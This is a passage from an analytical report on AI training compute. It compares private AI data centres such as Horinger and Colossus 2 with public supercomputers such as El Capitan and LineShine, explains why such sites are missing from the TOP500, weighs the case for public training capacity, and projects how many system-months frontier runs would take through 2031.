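Huawei's campus at Horinger is a useful comparison because it too relies on Chinese chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its power from the cooling units on the roofs. They looked for signs that the buildings were in use, such as water vapour above the towers and blurred fan blades, and matched the opening dates to Huawei's chip sales. They estimate the site is running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, while Nvidia's current chips have 2.5 times.

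The total of 81,000 H100-equivalents has a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye put it at 7% of Colossus 2, which matches the August figure for Colossus 2, but it is only 5.5% of the November figure. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI expects another building to open around 22 December, which would bring the Horinger site to 104,000 H100-equivalents and its share back to 7%.

Horinger is much smaller than the American sites but much larger than any public supercomputer. If its BF16 speed is in proportion to its 8-bit speed, it has seven times LineShine's BF16 peak. At 35% utilisation and 90% availability, it would need about 14 months for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, compared with 26 months for El Capitan. Uncertainty about the number of chips alone widens Horinger's estimate to between 8 and 32 months. A Chinese developer would therefore have little reason to ask for LineShine.

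China may have larger sites. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relays a report that the developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. At Horinger's computing power per megawatt, a full gigawatt of hardware would provide about 480,000 H100-equivalents. But the one-gigawatt rating may include cooling, and James also describes Z.ai's working clusters as having 10,000 chips each. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

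### Why the TOP500 omits most of these sites

The TOP500 ranks only systems whose owners voluntarily submit a Linpack score. Some owners run the benchmark while testing a new machine but don't submit the result (The Next Platform, 2025). Companies rarely explain why they don't submit, but John D. Cook's *Colossus versus El Capitan* suggests that a score may not matter to a company's business, or that its network may be too weak or its system too unstable to produce a good one.

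Benchmarking takes up machine time, but probably not much. JUPITER's record run occupied the whole machine for just over two hours. The same time on the chips that trained GPT-6 Astra would be less than 0.1% of a 109-day run. Tuning takes longer because engineers need repeated large tests to get a good score, and each test takes thousands of chips away from paying work.

Newer chips would also give companies lower Linpack scores to report. SoftBank's CHIE-4 gets 33 teraflop/s from each of its Blackwell chips on Linpack. At that rate, the first cluster at Colossus 2, with 110,000 GB200s, would score about 3.6 exaflop/s and easily beat LineShine. The 330,000 GB300s in the later clusters are at least as fast for training, but each has an FP64 peak of only about 1.3 teraflop/s, so together they would add less than half an exaflop/s.

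Microsoft's Eagle is the best-known exception. It ranked fifth in June 2025 with a score of 0.561 exaflop/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500*, and now ranks seventh. Eagle's 14,400 H100s are a small part of what Microsoft owns, since Fairwater Atlanta alone is equivalent to 53 Eagles. Other companies on the list, such as SoftBank, Samsung and Eni, also submitted machines far smaller than the leading AI sites.

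The November 2026 list had 27 new systems, or 5.4% of the total, down from 45 a year earlier. Xinhua reports that this is the lowest turnover in the list's history. The highest newcomer was Hangang, a South Korean machine with Nvidia GH200 chips, in 12th place with 0.343 exaflop/s. The combined Linpack speed of all 500 systems rose by only 4.4% in six months. 翁 cites the list's organisers, who think growth has moved to "AI factories". That fits the data-centre estimates, although a slow half-year could also reflect the uneven timing of government purchases.

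### Planned public machines

Lux, one of several AI-oriented supercomputers the US Department of Energy announced in October 2025, is now running at Oak Ridge. It uses AMD's MI355X accelerators, entered the November list at number 14, and is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department (Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Its Linpack score must be below Hangang's. An MI355X is about 32 times as fast in BF16 as in FP64, so Lux's BF16 peak is probably no more than about 20 exaflop/s, less than half of El Capitan's. It is useful for research but too small for the largest runs.

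Discovery, the second machine in the deal, is Frontier's successor. Oak Ridge planned to take delivery in 2028 and open it to users in 2029.

Solstice, a system planned for Argonne, could repeat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run in under five months at 35% utilisation and 90% availability. Nvidia and Oracle agreed to build it with 100,000 Blackwell chips, about as many as OpenAI used for that run, giving it a BF16 peak of about 250 exaflop/s. The announcement gave no date for Solstice, only for Equinox, a companion with 10,000 chips due in the first half of 2026. At CHIE-4's speed per chip, a complete Solstice would score 3.3 exaflop/s and lead the TOP500, but no such system appeared in the November list. Because of Oracle's role, it is also unclear how much of the machine public researchers would get.

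The European Union plans to build four or five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, funded jointly by public and private investors. In 2025 the European Commission set out to raise €20 billion for them, and it received 76 expressions of interest. The programme is still at an early stage compared with the private sites. Epoch AI's series on the largest sites includes only one data centre in the EU, a commercial one at Sines in Portugal that Microsoft uses.

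### The argument over public capacity

Supporters of public training capacity point out that almost nobody outside a few companies can experiment with training at the frontier. Researchers can question a finished commercial model, but to learn how a behaviour arises they need to control the training data and repeat the run with changes. Governments also want models for purposes that companies may neglect, such as smaller languages or sensitive public data, and many are uneasy about depending on a few foreign suppliers. Apertus is the best working example of public training. Unlike the leading companies, its developers published their data and methods.

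Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, and three existing public machines are fast enough to complete a run of that size in a year. This makes the case for using public machines stronger than it looked a year ago. But a public team without Anthropic's unpublished algorithms would need more compute to reach the same quality, or would have to rediscover the methods through its own experiments.

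The most obvious objection is cost. Epoch AI put the capital cost of Colossus 2 in August at $35.8 billion, or about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. A machine that could complete a run of GPT-6 Astra's size in a year would need about 97,000 H100-equivalents at industrial efficiency, or 153,000 at the efficiency assumed for El Capitan. At Colossus 2's price per H100-equivalent, that machine would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, several times the value of the AMD deal for two machines. The run would also take up the whole year, leaving no time for experiments, which take most of the research computing at the companies that have disclosed their spending.

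Government procurement also takes years, so a machine designed for today's largest run could be far behind by the time it opens. Dedicating an existing machine avoids the wait, but a year-long run on Frontier or Aurora would cancel dozens of projects in physics, chemistry and climate science, and the resulting model might still trail the commercial ones on release.

Training a frontier model at a public laboratory also raises a safety objection, because it would add a competitor to a race that many researchers already consider too fast. Open-science facilities expect their users to publish, but publishing a frontier model's parameters could help someone write malware or design a weapon. A secure facility would keep the parameters private but lose much of the openness that supporters want. The risk depends on the run. A model well behind the frontier adds little, and researchers can still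 use it to answer many questions about how training shapes behaviour.

There is a good case for public capacity for that kind of research, because runs of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP are large enough to study modern training methods, and JUPITER or Aurora could do the smaller ones in less than a month. Matching the largest private run is much harder to justify, since it would take billions of dollars and a research staff that public laboratories do not have, and the lead would probably not last.

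Renting is another option. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers had less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so a government could look elsewhere for chips. Anthropic rents all of SpaceX's older Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A government that rents also avoids owning chips that will soon be outdated. But it would have to bid against Anthropic and OpenAI in a tight market, where the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% by May 2026.

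## Projecting the number of system-months forward

The number of months a supercomputer would need for the largest training run is the run's compute divided by the compute the supercomputer can perform in a month, and these two quantities have grown at very different rates. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended a figure of four- to fivefold a year, so the rate has been fairly steady.

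The top Linpack score has grown much more slowly than training compute. TOP500 reported that Frontier took first place in June 2022 with 1.102 exaflop/s. LineShine took it four years later with twice that score, which is growth of about 19% a year. At fivefold annual growth, training compute increases 625-fold over the same four years, so its ratio to the top Linpack score rises more than 300-fold.

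### Why 16-bit speed took a different path

HPL measures FP64 speed, so its growth rate is the wrong one for projecting training time. The table compares four machines that have led the TOP500. Frontier's HPL score and chip count date from 2022, and El Capitan's are current.

| System | HPL (exaflop/s) | Dense 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | FP64 peak per chip (teraflop/s) | 16-bit peak per chip (teraflop/s) |
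|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 0.149 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 120 |
| Frontier | 1.102 | 14.4 | 54 | 383 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 44.1 | 63 | 981 |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 10.9 | 60 | 241 |

Summit was Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2018) lists Summit's 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips at 120 teraflop/s each in FP16, an older 16-bit format. Frontier's peak is based on the 9,408 nodes that HPCwire counted in 2022.

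The HPL score and the 16-bit peak diverged because chip designers changed how they divided the silicon between FP64 and 16-bit arithmetic. Between Summit and Frontier, FP64 speed per chip rose sevenfold and 16-bit speed only threefold, so the HPL score grew faster than the 16-bit peak. El Capitan's chips have 2.6 times the 16-bit speed of Frontier's but only slightly more FP64 speed. LineShine's processors match El Capitan's in FP64 but have a quarter of the 16-bit speed. As a result, the HPL record doubled between Frontier and LineShine while the record holder's 16-bit peak fell by about a quarter.

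HPL-MxP scores are no better for measuring the trend, because they rise as engineers improve the software. According to NVIDIA's *World's Fastest Supercomputer Triples Its Performance Record*, Summit reached 0.445 exaflop/s on an early version. That is only 13% of its 16-bit peak. Frontier's HPL-MxP score rose from 6.86 exaflop/s in June 2022 to 7.94 that November, while TOP500 recorded no change in its HPL score. Its HPL-MxP score is now 11.4 exaflop/s, 26 times Summit's, but its 16-bit peak is only a little over four times as high.

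### From days to years

The historical series below pairs each model with the highest-ranked machine with accelerators at the time. This leaves out LineShine and Fugaku, which led the list from 2020 to 2022. Every conversion uses the dense 16-bit peak, 35% utilisation and 90% availability, as in the first calculation for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | System | System-months |
|---|---|---|---|
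| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.15 × 10^23 | Summit | 0.12 (3.5 days) |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Frontier | 1.8 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | El Capitan | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10^26 | El Capitan | 26 |

The estimate of GPT-3's training compute uses the 6ND rule, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, training compute rose about 1,600-fold and the speed of the leading supercomputer rose 13-fold. The number of system-months therefore rose about 120-fold in five years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

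The ends of the series are more reliable than the middle. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 could be wrong by a factor of 31, so the converted time could be anywhere from two days to more than four years. The Grok 4 figure is also uncertain, because xAI's statements about the run were vague. Epoch AI estimates that it used 246 million H100-hours. Performing 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time would require 57% of the chips' peak BF16 throughput, which is high for a large cluster unless xAI did part of the training in FP8. Comparing the chips directly, at equal utilisation and with 90% availability on El Capitan, gives 8.5 months instead of 14. Even then, the number of system-months would have risen more than 70-fold since GPT-3.

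The most recent increase was smaller than the trend predicts. GPT-6 Astra used 1.9 times as much training compute as Grok 4, released 14 months earlier, while fivefold annual growth would have given more than six times as much. Two models are too few to establish a slowdown, especially when many of the newest models have no compute estimate. But a projection that starts from GPT-6 Astra will be lower than one that follows the fitted trend line.

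### The longest sensible run

A developer can't make up for a slow machine by training for as long as necessary, because hardware and training methods improve in the meantime. A competitor who starts later can finish at the same time with a better model. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a simple model. A developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and has to decide when to buy chips and start. If the speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, a run of L years before a deadline at time T performs an amount of work proportional to

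**L × e^(g(T − L))**

Waiting a little longer makes the chips faster by a proportion g for each year of delay, but removes a proportion 1/L of the training time. The two effects balance when

**L = 1/g**

A longer run would do less work by the deadline, because the developer would have bought slower chips. Improvements in training methods and growth in budgets also reward waiting, so their growth rates add to g:

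| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, methods and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The budget matters less if the developer can add chips during the run, since new money then speeds up training immediately. The limit is then 3.6 years if only hardware and budgets improve, and 10.2 months if methods improve too.

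In a later update, Epoch AI assumed that methods become three times as efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much speed per dollar. The natural logarithms of those factors are the continuous growth rates, so the longest sensible run is

1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.72 years, or 8.6 months.

The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Frontier runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, and at that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

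El Capitan's hardware is fixed, so delaying a training run on it could produce a model sooner only if training methods improved. A run of GPT-6 Astra's size would take 26 months if it started now. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer who waited nine and a half months would need 2.4 times less compute for an equally good model. Training would then take 10.9 months, and the model would be ready 20.4 months from now, more than five months sooner than without the delay.

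The model describes a limit better than it describes how developers make decisions. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, from a 2023 project by Harvard students and Epoch researchers, tested it on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, which ruled out only the strictest limit, then calculated as 5.4 months. But the chips were on average two and a half years out of date, so the developers had not been timing their purchases to get the most computation per dollar. New chips also come out only every year or two, so a few weeks' delay usually gains nothing. Developers can rent chips or keep using them after a run, which weakens the case for a long run on a small cluster.

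An Epoch researcher replied that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The researcher still expected a limit of about a year on training runs to hold while hardware and methods keep improving quickly. That seems right, since the pressure to release early also favours shorter runs.

### What the limit does to growth

Once runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only through more chips, faster chips or better utilisation. Removing the 1.4-fold yearly increase in duration would reduce fivefold yearly growth in compute to about 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that increase accounts for about a fifth of the growth, but Epoch AI attributes about a third of past scaling to longer runs. If a third is right, growth would fall to about 2.9-fold.

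Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites. Epoch AI's draft *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models trained across multiple clusters. But the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If the hardware for the largest run grew 3.6-fold a year, that run's share of the world's chips would double about every two years, which could continue for a while but not indefinitely.

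### Forecasts for 2028 and 2031

Vladimir Nesov has forecast training runs of 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a 2028 model and 2.2 × 10^29 for a 2031 model. Nesov based the forecast on the electricity a leading company could devote to pretraining, 3 gigawatts for the 2028 model and 11 for the 2031 model, and assumed three months of training in FP8 at 40% utilisation. On El Capitan, the two runs would take about 560 and 6,100 months, or 46 and 510 years.

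The table compares this forecast with four other calculations. The three that use a growth rate start from GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and project to September 2028 and September 2031. All use 35% utilisation and 90% availability.

| Assumption | 2028 (FLOP) | El Capitan months | 2031 (FLOP) | El Capitan months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold growth continues | 2.4 × 10^28 | 650 | 2.9 × 10^30 | 82,000 |
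| Fivefold until May 2027, then 3.6-fold | 1.5 × 10^28 | 420 | 6.8 × 10^29 | 19,000 |
| Nesov's forecast | 2 × 10^28 | 560 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 6,100 |
| Growth matches chip sales, at 2.5-fold | 5.9 × 10^27 | 160 | 9.2 × 10^28 | 2,500 |
| Nesov's forecast, reduced fourfold | 5 × 10^27 | 140 | 5.5 × 10^28 | 1,500 |

The last row shows the result if Nesov's later forecasts fell fourfold, as the forecast for Anthropic's next large model did after the company disclosed information about its training compute. Every number of months would be about 1.6 times as high at 25% utilisation and 80% availability, the lower efficiency that seems more likely for El Capitan.

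The estimates differ by less than a factor of five for 2028 but by a factor of more than 50 for 2031. Most of the 2031 spread comes from small differences in growth rate. Even Epoch AI's 90% interval for the trend, growth of four to six times a year, produces a nearly eightfold range after five years.

The 2028 run could still be plausible even if it needs hundreds of system-months, because private sites are growing much faster than public supercomputers. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, the site would complete 2 × 10^28 FLOP in just over four months. El Capitan could do fewer than two GPT-4-size runs a month. Solstice, a newer public machine, would reduce the 560 months to about 100 if completed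 as planned.

### Limits on data, power and money

Nesov assumes that developers have about 200 trillion tokens of distinct training data. The most efficient design for the 2028 run would use 900 trillion, so in the forecast the developer repeats the data about twice and builds a larger model than would otherwise be ideal. For the 2031 model, the developer repeats the data almost four times. A developer short of data can still perform the operations, but each one improves the model less, so a company might decide that such a large run isn't worth the cost.

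The power forecast depends on more efficient hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The 2031 run is 440 times as large and would use about 136 terawatt-hours at the same efficiency. But 11 gigawatts over three months supplies only 24 terawatt-hours, so the computers must do nearly six times as much training arithmetic per unit of electricity. FP8 could provide part of that improvement, but Nvidia's current chips gain much less from FP8 in training than their peak speeds suggest.

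Cost makes the fivefold trend harder to sustain than the growth in Nesov's forecast. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has been improving by 49% a year. If that improvement continues, the 2031 run in Nesov's forecast would cost about $20 billion. A run on the fivefold trend would cost about $260 billion, more than most companies could justify for one model.

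Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how much developers might invest in the reusable hardware for the largest training run. In its median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030, when the cluster costs $200 billion. Shortages of power and chips then slow investment growth to 20% a year. In the conservative scenario, disappointing progress makes investment level off at $30 billion.

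Spending has so far kept up with the faster path. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. With chips improving by 49% a year, that buys 4.5 to 6 times as much computing capacity each year. World chip sales are growing at only about half that rate, so these companies can sustain this growth only by taking a larger share of the supply.

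### Better methods and reinforcement learning

More efficient training methods could make the largest runs smaller. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the time it takes for the compute needed for a given level of performance to halve, which range from six to eight months. If training efficiency tripled each year, training a model as good as GPT-6 Astra would take El Capitan about three months in September 2028 instead of 26.

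Developers have usually used the compute saved by better methods to train better models, which is why training compute kept growing as methods improved. Whether they keep doing so depends on how much a larger run improves the model. Anthropic's models show that a company can compete at the frontier without matching the largest runs. If its competitors conclude the same, training compute could level off well before they run out of chips or money.

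The shift to reinforcement learning has already interrupted the trend once, when OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer attributed the pause in late 2025 to a shortage of chips and to the cheap gains still available from reasoning techniques. It expected both to be temporary, because companies were building data centres and the cost of post-training was rising towards that of pretraining. Josh You of Epoch AI predicted that no new pretraining run would reach 10^27 FLOP until 2027. GPT-6 Astra's estimated total training compute came within about 6% of that figure in September 2026, which supports the view that growth had only paused.

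Reinforcement learning can also make a given number of operations take more months, because memory speed often keeps its utilisation below that of pretraining. If half of a run's operations were reinforcement learning at half the utilisation of pretraining, the run would take 50% longer than the formula gives when it uses the pretraining figure for the whole run.
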